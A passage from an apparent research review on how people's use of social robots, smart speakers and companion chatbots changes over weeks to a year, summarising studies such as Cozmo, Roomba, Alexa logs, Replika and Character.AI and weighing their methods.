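Most children used Cozmo during the first two weeks. Acceptance dropped most steeply after two to four weeks, and just under 30% of the children used the robot consistently throughout. Few rejected it at the outset, and the rest either stopped later or alternated between using it and leaving it alone, sometimes for weeks. Counting users in a single week would have made some of the children who alternated look as if they had quit.

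Competition from other toys and a lack of motivation were the strongest reasons for not using Cozmo. According to the university's account, the decline did not seem to come from fading novelty or disappointed expectations. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because most of the other toys were presumably also in the house during the first two weeks, when the children chose Cozmo. Cozmo's appeal relative to those toys then changed, and novelty decay is an obvious possible cause. An eight-year-old who no longer feels like playing with a robot may also call this a lack of motivation, whatever caused it.

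When checked against the usage data, the children's questionnaires captured the pattern of use well but were less suitable for measuring exactly how much a child had played. The timing of the decline is therefore more reliable than any estimate of hours played that relies on the children's own reports. The same caution applies to household studies that have no logs.

### What the children thought Cozmo was

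Testing Smedegaard's claim that people stay unsure what a robot is requires asking owners the same question repeatedly. Kühne, Peter and colleagues (2024) did this over eight weeks with 342 children from the Cozmo project. The children rated four statements on a scale from one to five, including that Cozmo can be happy and angry and that it can think for itself. A higher average means that the child sees the robot as more humanlike.

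The average was 2.88 when the children had only watched a 26-second video. It rose to 3.42 after half an hour of play and was 3.43 two weeks later, then slipped to 3.28, 3.24 and finally 3.22. A researcher who stopped after the first session would have overestimated the later level by 0.2 points, a small error on this scale. About three-fifths of the original rise remained at the end.

The average combines two groups. The 266 children in the larger group started at 3.10 and kept most of the rise. The other 76 started at 2.14, rose by about as much, and returned to their starting level within six weeks. Children who had seen more real robots on television, online or in print were more likely to be in the first group. Age, sex, trouble with other children and one kind of curiosity did not predict which group a child was in.

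So the children's view of Cozmo changed much less than their use of it. One reason may be that many had stopped playing with the robot, so they had no new evidence about it and answered the last waves from memory. The early answers are also less reliable, because in the first two waves after the robot arrived, children's ratings of the four statements agreed less with one another than they did later. Kühne and colleagues suggest that the children may still have been making up their minds, which fits Smedegaard's argument that early responses are informative.

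### Expectations before and after the first day

De Graaf and colleagues attribute some of the dropout from the Karotz study to a gap between people's expectations and their experience. Ylva Fernaeus and colleagues had described something similar in 2010, after six families lived with Pleo, a robotic toy dinosaur, for two to ten months. The families' experiences with Pleo did not match their initial hopes. They expected a toy but kept comparing it with a living pet.

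Some people expect less of a robot than they get. For *Novelty Experience in Prolonged Interaction*, Abendschein, Edwards and Edwards (2022) gave furry robot kittens to students at an American university during the Covid-19 pandemic and interviewed nine of them after six weeks. The kitten purred, meowed and moved its paws when someone stroked its back, but it could not walk or learn. Five students had expected more, including one with three cats at home who found that the robot did not behave enough like a cat. Five were pleasantly surprised, for instance because they had imagined hard white plastic instead of fur. At least one student must have been in both groups.

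The students generally handled the kitten often at first and less later. One kept hoping for a while that it would learn new actions. Abendschein and colleagues distinguish three kinds of novelty: the imagined robot, working out what the real one does, and other people's reactions to it. The first is close to what other researchers call expectation, and it can end within a minute of unboxing the robot. Each new visitor's reaction could make the kitten interesting again. But the researchers interviewed the students only once, at the end, so the students were reconstructing their expectations after six weeks with the real robot.

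For comparison, *Domestic Robot Ecology* (Sung, Grinter and Christensen, 2010) studied the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner with an obvious use and hardly any social behaviour. In the 30 households, 48 adults rated the robot on a seven-point scale before and after first running it. Ratings for usefulness rose only from 4.93 to 5.19, a change that could be due to chance. Ratings for intelligence rose from 3.6 to 4.04, and for emotional attachment from 3.92 to 4.42. The first session therefore mainly improved people's opinion of the robot's social side. In one home, two small boys chased the robot and shouted that it was alive.

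Households treated the robot less socially over time. Thirteen named their Roomba in the first two weeks, and only six new names followed in the rest of the six months. The number of households that talked to it fell from 19 to 12. For about the first month, people also ran it more often than their floors required. They forgave accidents, such as a broken mirror, because they thought the robot was still learning its way around. A survey in those weeks would probably have understated how much the faults would bother people later.

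Before delivery, every household marked its whole indoor area on a floor plan for the Roomba to clean. P25 had marked three floors but, like P20, gave the robot less to clean than planned, running it only in busy areas such as the living room and kitchen. People first thought of the robot as a tool, responded to it socially when it arrived, and finally treated it as a tool again, but one for particular jobs that needed preparation and upkeep.

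Although the Roomba was useful, some participants stopped using it for practical reasons rather than because the novelty wore off. P22 had said beforehand that he would not use a robot if he had to clear the floor for it, and he stopped after a few runs for that reason. P9 liked the cleaning but gave up after five months because the machine kept breaking down.

### Holidays, chores and guilt

Some declines have little to do with the robot. Cagiltay and colleagues lent a reading robot to 14 families for four weeks in summer. The children, aged ten to 12 and not very interested in science, read popular-science books aloud to it, and it commented on the story and the science. All 14 used it in the first week, but by the fourth week, four did not use it at all. Three families had gone away for a week, and others had visitors, sports or short trips. Two of the children who were away started using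 it again after their holiday, so a break does not always end use. The same four-week study in term time might have found a different pattern of use.

Between the first and fourth weeks, children began reading with the robot less often but for longer at a time, so whether engagement fell depends on which measure a researcher uses. Three children read with it at least daily in the first week, and none did in the fourth. The number who read for more than 15 minutes at a time rose from six to nine of the 14.

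The interviews also show why individual children stopped using the robot. Penny enjoyed it but had run out of books that interested her. Allen liked the books but found reading aloud slow, so he kept reading without the robot. His parent said that regular reminders had turned an exciting activity into a chore. A log of robot sessions would show only that both children had stopped using it, not that Allen was still reading.

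Some children continued partly because they were in a study. A boy called Murphy read about once a week, mostly on the day of his interview with the researchers, and three children said the payment at the end was part of their motivation. Household studies can therefore exaggerate lasting interest as well as understate it. A parent's reminder or a researcher's visit could hide a decline until after the study ends.

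Sessions can also continue while attention falls. Jain, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Engagement in Long-Term, In-Home Socially Assistive Robot Interventions for Children*, filmed seven autistic children who played maths games at home with a robot called Kiwi for a month. Trained annotators marked in each video frame whether the child was engaged, which meant paying full attention, responding at once to the robot or asking someone in the room for help. The children were engaged 65% of the time on average, and individual averages ranged from 48% to 84%.

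Engagement fell significantly in all seven children. One child's engagement dropped from 82% in the first tenth of the month's interaction to 19% in the last tenth. With so few children, the average could easily be different in another group, but one unusual child or dropout is unlikely to explain a decline in all seven. All the children still improved in reasoning skills. The robot, Kiwi, adjusted the difficulty for each child, and children may learn from games that no longer hold their full attention. No group played the same games without Kiwi, so the children may have tired of the maths rather than the robot.

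Jain and colleagues also found that children were engaged about 70% of the time if the robot had spoken in the past minute, and less than half the time otherwise. They say this supports using well-timed speech to regain a child's attention. But engagement may also lead the robot to speak, because a child who is busy playing gives it more to comment on.

*Mixed-Method Long-Term Robot Usage* (Ostrowski, Breazeal and Park, 2022) combined usage logs with accounts from older adults who hosted a robot for one to 12 months. The factors that affected use included the robot's persona, its movement, its habit of starting interactions, whether it met expectations, and feelings of guilt. Someone who switches a robot on out of guilt adds to the usage log without necessarily liking the robot or wanting to use it, so researchers need interviews to interpret even an objective record of use.

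A newly arrived robot can also be unwelcome. In *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline*, some participants were confused or uncomfortable at first. By the end of the trial they accepted and liked the robot, even though they talked to it less than in the first week. The amount they talked to it seemed to level off. Their early discomfort is consistent with a negative novelty effect, and a first-day survey of these people would have been too pessimistic.

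### Why one panel recovered

The Karotz panel measured opinions of the robot, while the Cozmo panel mainly measured use. Both trends could occur in the same home, as they did among the older adults who talked to their robot less and liked it more. The Cozmo panel ended after eight weeks, about when the novelty of Karotz had worn off, so it could not show whether children returned to the robot in the third month. That seems unlikely for children who had given it up weeks earlier, but less so for those who still used it occasionally.

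Usefulness may account for some of the difference. Karotz could replace the radio and the alarm clock, while Cozmo had to be more fun than a child's other toys. In her doctoral thesis, *Living with robots*, de Graaf calls usefulness a requisite for accepting social robots. The Roomba study fits this view, since people kept using the robot for the jobs it did well. But the reading robot also had a purpose, and its use still fell within a month, perhaps because a robot that is useful to a parent who wants a child to read more isn't necessarily useful to the child.

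Age is harder to assess because nobody gave the same robot to adults and children under the same conditions. Children showed clear declines with Cozmo, Kiwi and the reading robot, but the students, who were adults, also handled their robot kittens less as the weeks went by. Those kittens had little practical use. Children may tire faster, but a robot's purpose may matter as much as its user's age.

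The two panels also differed in who remained in the study. In the Cozmo project, 336 of the 342 children in the analysis by Kühne and colleagues took part in the last wave, so the results still included children who had lost interest. Only seven of the 21 Karotz interviewees remained at six months. De Graaf and colleagues note that the interviews became more positive about the robot's benefits once the people who rejected it had left. This survivor bias could produce a recovery even if nobody changed their mind. The ratings came from a larger group than the interviews, so dropout may have been lower there. Still, the different measures and uneven dropout could explain much of the contrast between the panels, even if adults and children lose interest in the same way.

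### When use ends and attachment does not

Families can be unwilling to give up a robot they no longer use. In 2025, Zhao and McEwen went back to 19 families who had a Luka, a robot that reads picture books aloud, and who had taken part in a study in 2021. The families had bought the robot when their children were between three and six. The children were now seven to ten and no longer needed its lessons. By the families' own accounts, use dropped sharply after the first year and then settled at a low level, but 18 of the 19 still had the robot.

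Twelve families described an emotional attachment. Eight children called the robot a friend or part of the family. When the battery ran out in one home, a nine-year-old boy cried that they had killed it, and he calmed down once it restarted. A follow-up that measured only minutes of use would have missed how much the robot mattered to him.

Keeping a robot is weaker evidence of attachment than crying over one. Eleven families valued Luka as a symbol or memento, and their attachment may be to the child's early years rather than to the robot. One parent said that getting rid of it would feel wrong, like throwing away a gift. Other families had found new uses for it or passed it on to a younger sibling. The families had also chosen and paid for the robot, unlike the participants in most household studies. The interviewers asked directly about attachment and symbolic value, which may have encouraged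 people to describe the robot more warmly than they otherwise would.

The Karotz interviews support the same conclusion, but with weaker evidence. Emotional attachment made up 2% of the coded experiences at two months and 8% at six months. At six months, most of the seven remaining participants expected to miss the robot if someone took it away. Participants could keep the robot, so the study didn't test this prediction. People may predict their own sadness badly, so a better test is to remove the robot and observe how they react, as researchers did in a trial with a robot called Qrobot.

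Among Roomba owners, social responses faded while use continued. By six months, many households had built a routine around the robot and folded up their rugs before each run. However, Sung and colleagues found that people who still saw the Roomba as a social agent and responded to it emotionally were likely to put more effort into maintaining it.

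## Usage logs and interviews from voice assistant owners

A smart speaker is a loudspeaker with a built-in voice assistant, such as the Amazon Echo with Alexa or the Google Home with Google Assistant. Amazon and Google log the commands people give, and owners can download these logs. Researchers can use them to see commands from months earlier without relying on people's memory or making the visits that kept some households using a borrowed robot. As in the robot studies, though, logs can't show why people stopped using their speakers.

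### What people ask for, month after month

Tawfiq Ammari of the University of Michigan and researchers at Mozilla and Yahoo collected logs from 170 voice assistant owners for a 2019 paper, which Mozilla summarised. Trippas, Gallagher and Mackenzie collected logs from 173 Google Assistant users for *Re-evaluating the Command-and-Control Paradigm in Conversational Search Interactions* (2024).

| Device or assistant | Users | Log entries | Period | Commonest uses |
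|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 82 | 193,665 | May 2015 to August 2017, 210 days per user on average | Music, search, home control |
| Google Home | 88 | 65,499 | September 2016 to July 2017, 110 days per user on average | Search, music, home control |
| Google Assistant | 173 | 627,978 | About three years to December 2023 | Home control, playing media, pausing and volume |

Frank Bentley and colleagues had already analysed the same 65,499 Google Home commands in 2018, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Bentley's team found that owners seldom explored new topics, although some kinds of command grew longer as people tried new ways of talking to the device.

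The mix of commands seems to have changed little between the two sets of logs. Bentley's group classed 40% of commands as audio, 6% as weather and 6% as alarms. Trippas and colleagues found about 40%, 5% and 6% in the later logs, which came from different people. The teams sorted commands differently, so the close match is partly luck. Still, the figures give no sign that owners had moved on to more ambitious requests.

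Conversation was rare in the later logs. More than half of the sessions had only one interaction, and only 14% had four or more. Fewer than 2% included an answer taken from a web page, and 64 of the 173 users never received one. The researchers examined 70 sessions with at least five such answers. In most of these, people asked follow-up questions as they learned more, but the sessions came from only 26 users, and five of them accounted for more than half. Jokes still appeared in the logs, grouped with greetings in a category of general remarks that made up 5% of spoken commands.

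The most active users had more than 500 interactions a month for the whole three years, while the least active often went months without any. The heavy users look steady partly because the researchers ranked people by total interactions over the whole period, so someone who used the speaker heavily for six months and then gave up would rank well below the top. The researchers also recruited people who still had a Google Assistant device in late 2023, which excluded anyone who had thrown theirs away by then.

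Averages can also hide lapses in use. According to Mozilla, Alexa owners gave 18.2 commands a day and Google Home owners 23.2, counting only days on which they used the device. Across all the days the logs cover, the averages are about 11 for Alexa and seven for Google Home. Google Home owners therefore look like the heavier users only when days without use are left out.

### The first weeks with a smart speaker

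Studies that follow new owners from the first day show a clearer decline. For *Assumptions Checked*, Beneteau, Guan and colleagues (2020) gave ten families an Echo Dot, a small Amazon speaker, for a month and recorded what they said to it. Each family used it for a steadily narrower range of things. Families learned what it could do by trial and error, from friends and relatives, and by asking the device, more than from the manufacturer's emails. A month is too short to show where the narrowing stops.

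Amazon's data suggest that owners do much of their exploring soon after setup. Bloomberg Businessweek obtained internal planning documents from 2018 to 2021, and Tech Monitor summarised some of their contents. Most owners had found half the features they would ever use within three hours of switching the device on, and most used only three voice functions: playing music, setting timers and turning on lights.

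*Alexa, Why Are You Still Here?* (Anand, 2021) reported from the same documents that, in certain years, 15% to 25% of new Alexa users were no longer active in their second week. Amazon disputed the account, saying that the vast majority of customers who register a device are still active a month later. Both statements can be true, because a loss of 15% to 25% still leaves most new users active.

A team at KAIST, a South Korean university, followed eight households of first-time Echo users for 12 weeks with diaries, surveys and interviews. The households lost interest in Alexa and eventually used it very little. The team attributed this partly to expectations, which depended on the device's voice, physical form and fixed place in the home.

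This result is less encouraging than the three-year logs suggest. Recruitment is a likely reason, since the KAIST team could observe people who stopped using their assistants, whereas people who donate years of logs have mostly kept using theirs. Eight households are also too few to estimate how common abandonment is.

Older adults in one study stopped using an Echo for similar reasons. They had struggled to find anything valuable to do with it and doubted that they needed it. But ten residents interviewed at a care community had used Alexa for at least a year. They belonged to a training programme and had flyers listing popular features and their commands. Perhaps the training helped them discover features that others missed, but the interviews did not include people who had dropped out of the programme.

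### How failed requests narrow use

Interviews can explain what happens between users' first experiments with an assistant and their settled routine. For *Like Having a Really bad PA*, Luger and Sellen interviewed 14 people, mostly in Britain, in the winter of 2014–15. All regularly used a voice assistant on a phone or tablet. Ten used Apple's Siri, and the others used Google Now or Microsoft's Cortana. Regular users were a minority. In a survey from about that time, 98% of iPhone users had tried Siri, but only 30% used it regularly.

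All but one of the 14 users began by playing with their assistants, asking for jokes and looking for funny replies that the makers had hidden in the software. This showed them what they could ask, but it also made the assistants seem cleverer than they were. One user, Denise, was surprised that Siri handled jokes so well but failed to understand her ordinary requests.

Next they tried real tasks in everyday language, such as asking whether to take an umbrella. When that failed, they dropped words, spoke more slowly or changed their accent until they got a result. If an important task kept failing, usually between two and six times, they made up their minds about the assistant. Sarah, a magazine editor, gave it the benefit of the doubt before deciding that it was "always going to be rubbish".

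Owners then often used the assistant only for very basic tasks such as setting reminders. Allan, a doctoral student, stopped trying to book cinema tickets after several failed attempts. He also avoided making calls by voice because he feared the assistant would ring someone he had not spoken to for years. People stopped making requests that had failed, and their loss of trust kept them from trying others where a mistake would be embarrassing.

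A simple model shows why this process favours routine commands so strongly. Suppose that an owner drops a kind of request after three failures in a row, and that each attempt fails with probability *q*, independently of the others. The average number of attempts before the owner gives up is then:

(1 − *q*³) / (*q*³ × (1 − *q*))

The failure rates in this example are invented. If an owner tries one kind of request once a day and 60% of attempts fail, the owner gives up after about nine days. If 30% fail, it takes about 51 days, and if 5% fail, about 23 years. Modest differences in reliability can therefore produce very large differences in how long people keep asking.

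Failures are not really independent, because an assistant that can't understand someone's accent will fail that person repeatedly. They may therefore give up much sooner than the formula predicts. Four of the five women Luger and Sellen interviewed said their assistant couldn't reliably recognise their voice, a problem the men had less consistently.

Giving up also prevents people from learning that the assistant has improved. An owner who no longer tries to book cinema tickets won't notice when bookings start to work, and can go on expecting them to fail. Most of the 14 did not know whether their assistant could learn. Those who knew about software updates thought that voice recognition had improved afterwards, but often wondered whether they had imagined it.

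People with less technical knowledge tended to expect more at first. When a task failed, they were more likely to conclude that the assistant couldn't learn, and they experimented less afterward. Many blamed themselves. People who knew how hard speech recognition is had expected less and were more forgiving. This pattern fits expectation disconfirmation, but lower expectations did not always bring satisfaction. Emily, a regional manager, said that the product had improved and she had lowered her expectations, but it still didn't meet them.

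A clear purpose seemed to help people persist. Andy, who advised people with physical and mental health problems, had bought an iPhone to see whether Siri could help his clients. He skipped the jokes, forgave more errors and kept testing what it could do. But the interviews took place after at least a month of use, so satisfied users may have remembered early failures as less serious than they were.

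People also tired of features that worked, so failure can't explain the whole decline in use. Families with small children enjoyed the jokes and songs, but their engagement dipped once the amusement had passed. Habituation better explains that dip, while failure explains why people stopped using the assistants for harder tasks. The two problems need different remedies, since adding new jokes would not fix failed cinema bookings.

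### Why totals stay level while owners are disappointed

A log can show steady use in a home where people express a lot of disappointment in interviews. Suppose a household gives 70 commands in its first week, 25 for music, timers and lights and 45 for jokes, questions and experiments. Three months later it still gives 70 commands a week, but 65 are for music, timers and lights. The total hasn't changed, but the household has given up on most of what it hoped the speaker would do, and people talk about those lost hopes when an interviewer asks about their expectations.

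The number of commands is also a poor measure of how much people value an assistant. An evening of music may take one command to start, several to skip songs and another to stop. Commands such as stopping, pausing and changing the volume made up 17% of the spoken commands that Trippas and colleagues studied. In the earlier logs, owners asked to lower the volume nearly twice as often as to raise it. Mozilla took this as a sign that the default was too loud for most homes, a fault that would add to the number of commands.

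Failed requests can have the same effect when people repeat them. One owner, Brad, was frustrated that he had to name the kitchen light because "turn the light off" did not work there. If he forgot, he would need two commands to switch off one light. Misunderstood or misheard speech made up 17% of the Google Home entries and 11% of the Alexa entries, though the two companies log errors differently. The number of different kinds of request per week, which is close to what Beneteau's team tracked, would better show whether use is narrowing.

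Most logs also pool everyone in the home, so a parent's drop in use can go unnoticed when a child takes an interest in the assistant. Alex Sciuto and colleagues (2018) analysed more than 278,000 commands from 75 Alexa users and visited seven homes, where every household described children talking to Alexa. *He Is Just Like Me* (Garg and Sengupta, 2020) combined Google Home logs with interviews of 18 families to study adults' and children's use separately.

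Even a complete log omits what people say after the assistant has finished. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults’ Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) describes a four-week study in which researchers recorded older adults' exchanges with an assistant at home, plus the ten seconds after each one. A sigh or a complaint in those seconds could indicate that the person had abandoned the request rather than succeeded.

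Many owners are content with narrow use. In the survey by Trippas and colleagues, 85% of respondents were satisfied with Google Assistant, though most of these chose "moderately". They may have come to expect only timers and light control from it and judged it by that standard, which would be expectation drift. They answered the survey only once, so their answers can't show whether they had expected more when they bought it.

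### Alexa+ and the return of conversation

These logs come from assistants that handled mostly short commands. Amazon and Google have since begun replacing them with Alexa+ and Gemini for Home, which are built on large language models and can hold longer conversations. If owners stopped conversing only because the old assistants were bad at it, they should start again with the new ones.

Amazon's figures suggest that Alexa+ has increased use of the assistant, at least at first. When Amazon opened the service to all customers in the United States, it said that people were interacting with Alexa+ more than twice as much as with the original Alexa. By its account, they had moved from formulaic requests to more complex ones, and some conversations continued over several days. Customers also kept using Alexa for their usual tasks. In March 2026, Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026) reported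 Amazon's figure that customers complete three times as many purchases through Alexa+ as through the original.

But these comparisons do not show how long the increase lasts. Part of the rise could be a novelty effect from the update. People who tried Alexa+ early may also have been keener than the average owner. The new assistant can keep listening after it replies and sometimes asks whether a remark was meant for it, so a task that used to take one command may now count as several interactions.

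Reviewers' accounts cover longer periods, though each describes only one home. A Fortune reviewer (2025) had used the old Alexa for music, timers and children's questions, but over the years it seemed to get worse, and the family lost interest and patience. The reviewer got to know Alexa+ to write an article, a reason most lapsed owners don't have. A Consumer Reports reviewer who had used Alexa+ since October 2025 called it much better, particularly for controlling a smart home, but still ran into occasional odd glitches. If the old pattern holds, a few such glitches in the same task could make an owner stop asking.

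Routine use of Alexa was still very common shortly before Alexa+ reached Japan in October 2026. According to the Tanoshii News article *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), Amazon said at the launch event that customers in Japan had interacted with Alexa nearly 30 billion times in three years, and that Alexa had carried out more than 2.6 billion smart-home actions in the latest year. If interactions were spread evenly over the three years, home control would be roughly a quarter of the latest year's total, about the same share as in the Google Assistant logs. The comparison is rough because one command can trigger several actions.

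These figures don't show whether old expectations hold people back from using the new assistants. A direct test would compare long-time Alexa owners with people whose first smart speaker came with Alexa+, and count how many kinds of request each group makes over several months. If past failures still discourage people, the long-time owners should try fewer kinds of request, especially those the old Alexa handled badly. The two groups would need to be similar in age and technical knowledge, which can also affect how people use an assistant. Amazon already has the logs for this comparison, but outside researchers would have to recruit owners and collect each person's logs.

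## Following companion chatbot users for months

Unlike a smart speaker, a companion chatbot mainly offers conversation, like a friend, partner or confidant, so we might expect people to tire of it once they know how it talks. Researchers have followed users for between three weeks and about a year, without randomly assigning what they received. Interest in one chatbot fell from the first conversation, while many users of another grew closer to it over 12 weeks.

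### Mitsuku and Replika

Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis of Tilburg University asked 118 people, mostly students, to chat with Mitsuku seven times over three weeks, about three days apart, and to fill in a questionnaire each time. Mitsuku had repeatedly won the Loebner Prize, a contest for humanlike chatbots, but ratings of social attraction, self-disclosure, intimacy and other processes that build friendships fell over the seven conversations.

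In *Interview on chatbots*, Van Zundert (2019) asked the two researchers what went wrong. At first, participants were surprised that they could hold a conversation with a chatbot and found it funny, but most felt disappointed after a few chats. Mitsuku repeated itself, barely recalled earlier conversations and sometimes gave baffling or inappropriate replies. Repetition could cause habituation. Forgetting is more likely to disappoint, because people expect a second conversation to build on the first. A test with only one conversation can't reveal forgetting between conversations.

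Mitsuku also revealed little about itself. For *I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other* (2022), researchers coded a random sample of 60 of the conversations. The chatbot asked more questions and used more humour than the participants, but disclosed less personal information. Participants disclosed more when it asked more questions, but its own lack of disclosure may have made it harder for them to feel close to it.

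Users of Replika, an app in which people name a chatbot and shape its character through conversation, had a different experience. Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues (2022), in *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships*, interviewed 25 new users over 12 weeks and found that closeness grew gradually. This mostly fit social penetration theory, which holds that people become closer as they tell each other more, and more personal, things about themselves.

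Users differed widely in when they began to confide in Replika and in what happened afterwards. Those who grew close to it valued the variety of activities it offered and the chance to reflect on themselves. Unpredictable events and technical problems hindered other relationships and could end them. Those endings had more to do with faults in the app than with boredom, although 25 interviews are too few to establish how common each reason is.

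Skjuve's doctoral thesis, *A Qualitative Exploration of Human–Chatbot Relationship Development* (2025), adds a questionnaire study of 28 new users over the same length of time. The samples overlap, and many of the 28 were probably also among the 25, so the two studies aren't independent evidence. The range of topics sometimes narrowed as a relationship matured. Self-disclosure followed four patterns, depending on what users felt they gained or lost by it. Some users found it intimate to talk about their day, so a researcher who counted topics or looked for secrets might record a decline that those users did not feel.

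In earlier interviews with 18 people who had established Replika relationships, Skjuve found that users might talk to the chatbot less once the relationship was stable but still value it. Most of the 18 had started out of curiosity, and almost all said the relationship had become close, according to *Could a chatbot be your friend or romantic partner?*, an article from SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute where Skjuve worked. But she found them through online groups for Replika users, which people who had tired of the app had little reason to join. The 12-week studies are better evidence because they began with new users, so researchers could observe some of them stopping.

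The Mitsuku and Replika studies differ in at least three ways that could explain their results. Croes and Antheunis assigned a chatbot to people who had not asked for one, while Skjuve's participants had already chosen Replika. Mitsuku relied on scripted replies, whereas Replika has used several techniques, including large language models. The Mitsuku study averaged questionnaire scores, which can hide a few people who grew attached, while Skjuve's interviews bring out individual stories. Comparing the two studies cannot separate these explanations. Assigning Replika to people at random, as Guingrich and Graziano (2025) did in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, at least removes the effect of choice.

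### A new chatbot for people who already have one

People who already have a companion bring expectations from it to the next chatbot they use. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), Hwang, Li and colleagues surveyed 303 users of Replika or Character.AI, a platform where people talk to fictional or user-made characters. They then invited those with records of repeated use to chat once a week for four weeks with a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 language model. The chatbot could draw on its earlier sessions with each person. In the first week 110 people took part, and 84 remained by the fourth.

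After each session, participants rated the study chatbot on the same 22 measures they had used for their own companion. The table shows how much lower they rated it on four of these measures. The scales generally ran from one to seven. Engagement is a questionnaire score for how involved people felt, not a count of messages.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
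| Engagement | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

In the first week, people rated the new chatbot almost as highly as their own companion on many measures. The gap widened in the second week on 16 of the 22 measures, then shrank. Hwang and colleagues attribute the high initial ratings to a carry-over effect, because people's ratings of their own companion predicted their ratings of the new chatbot. If so, a single session with experienced users partly measures their relationship with a different product. Novelty could also have raised the first ratings, and the study can't distinguish the two effects because all the participants already had a companion.

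The later recovery resembles the one among owners of the Karotz rabbit robot. Dropout is again a possible cause, since 11 people left between the second and fourth weeks. Familiarity or the chatbot's growing record of what each person had told it could also explain the recovery.

Hwang and colleagues also predict that people would rate the two chatbots the same after two to four more sessions. They fitted a curve with a squared term to each measure and extended it beyond the data, but such a curve can't level off. By time point eight, the end of the range containing most of their predictions, the attachment curve would put the study chatbot nearly three points above the person's own companion. The data support a partial recovery within a month, but not a forecast beyond that.

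The researchers describe the study chatbot as generic and not designed for companionship, but their instructions began by telling the model it was an AI companion and should listen to whatever users had on their minds. The results may therefore not apply to chatbots people use for practical tasks, such as fixing a spreadsheet.

### A year with Character.AI

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users in the United States and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. They measured interaction intensity by combining daily chatting time with questions about how far chatbots had become part of a person's routine and emotional life. They also measured use of chatbots for companionship and willingness to disclose personal matters.

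How intensively people chatted at the start predicted how intensively they chatted a year later, with a standardised coefficient of 0.43. Other things being equal, a person who started one standard deviation above average was likely to be about 0.43 standard deviations above it at follow-up. The corresponding coefficients were 0.49 for companionship use and 0.14 for self-disclosure. People who chatted intensively at the start also tended to report more companionship use (0.32) and self-disclosure (0.28) later.

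These coefficients measure how consistently people kept their rank relative to one another, not how much they used chatbots. If everybody halved their use, the heaviest users would still be the heaviest and the coefficient could stay high, so this kind of persistence is compatible with novelty decay. On a seven-point scale, average agreement with "I feel out of touch" after a while without chatbots fell from 3.54 to 2.72, and average pride in using them fell from 4.03 to 2.84. But the second averages come from the smaller group who returned, so the drops mix changes within people with differences between the groups.

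Of the 439 people who returned for the follow-up, 108 (about a quarter) had stopped using chatbots. People who had used them more intensively at the start were more likely to continue, with the odds nearly doubling for each standard deviation of intensity. Those who said they came mainly for companionship were not detectably more or less likely to continue.

The other 331 described their relationship with chatbots in a few keywords at both times, and a language model sorted the answers. The number describing some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217. This looks like modest expectation drift, with people coming to see a chatbot as company as well as a tool or a toy. The share describing a supportive companion rose only from 40.2% to 42.3%, and the share describing a romantic partner from 3.3% to 3.6%. More people also listed several uses the second time, which by itself makes a mention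 of companionship more likely.

Neither result is much evidence about novelty. Participants had to have used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters, and half had used the platform for over a year. The study therefore excluded anyone who tried it for a week and lost interest. Among participants, length of prior use predicted neither later intensity nor whether they continued. This could be because the novelty effect had mostly worn off before they joined, or because there had never been much of one.

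The loss of 63% of participants adds further uncertainty. The share of the original group that had quit could be anywhere from 9%, if every missing person was still chatting, to 72%, if they had all quit. Most of the missing people had left Prolific, the website that recruited them, which may have had nothing to do with chatbots. However, heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their models for such differences, but no adjustment can recover the answers the missing people would have given.

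Their main finding is that sustained use predicts lower well-being because people spend less time with others in person. The links are small. Heavier chatbot use at follow-up was associated with less in-person contact (−0.17), and more in-person contact was associated with higher well-being (0.14). Multiplying the two gives the indirect association, so a person one standard deviation higher in chatbot use would score about 0.02 standard deviations lower in well-being through reduced in-person contact. Well-being a year earlier was a much stronger predictor of well-being at follow-up (0.73).

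The model provides weak support for the abstract's claim that reduced contact mainly explains the link with well-being. After the researchers accounted for in-person contact, an association of −0.06 between intensity and well-being remained. This was larger than the indirect association through contact, though it could be due to chance. The researchers measured in-person contact only at follow-up, at the same time as chatbot use and well-being. People might have lost touch with friends for other reasons and then turned to chatbots, which would produce the same figures.

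### Emotional use in ChatGPT's logs

With company logs, researchers don't have to find users again, but they can't see how someone who has left is doing. Phang, Lampe, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations to find signs of emotional use, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, even among heavy users of the voice mode. Very heavy users also reported more signs of dependence.

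With use this concentrated, an average is a poor measure of typical use. Suppose one user in 100 sends 40 emotional messages a week and the other 99 send one each. If the first user doubles to 80, the average rises by nearly 30%, although the other 99 haven't changed. Tracking heavy users over time can also mislead, because people selected during an unusually busy period will tend to use the chatbot less later, whether or not they have tired of it. Researchers need to follow each person's use separately and start before it peaks.

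### When Replika changed

Zhang and colleagues could not see what Character.AI changed during the year between their surveys, but an abrupt change at Replika was obvious to users. On 3 February 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika's company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company then removed erotic role-play, a subscriber feature, worldwide and without warning. Chatbots that had flirted with their users now replied "let's change the subject". Some users who had never paid also said that their Replika's personality had changed.

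*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Users wrote about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day before the update, and about 141 negative and 60 positive posts a day afterwards. The share of negative posts rose by about 11 percentage points and stayed higher on nearly every day for the rest of the month. That share barely changed over the same weeks of 2022 and fell slightly after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither seasonal swings nor a general dislike of updates can explain the reaction.

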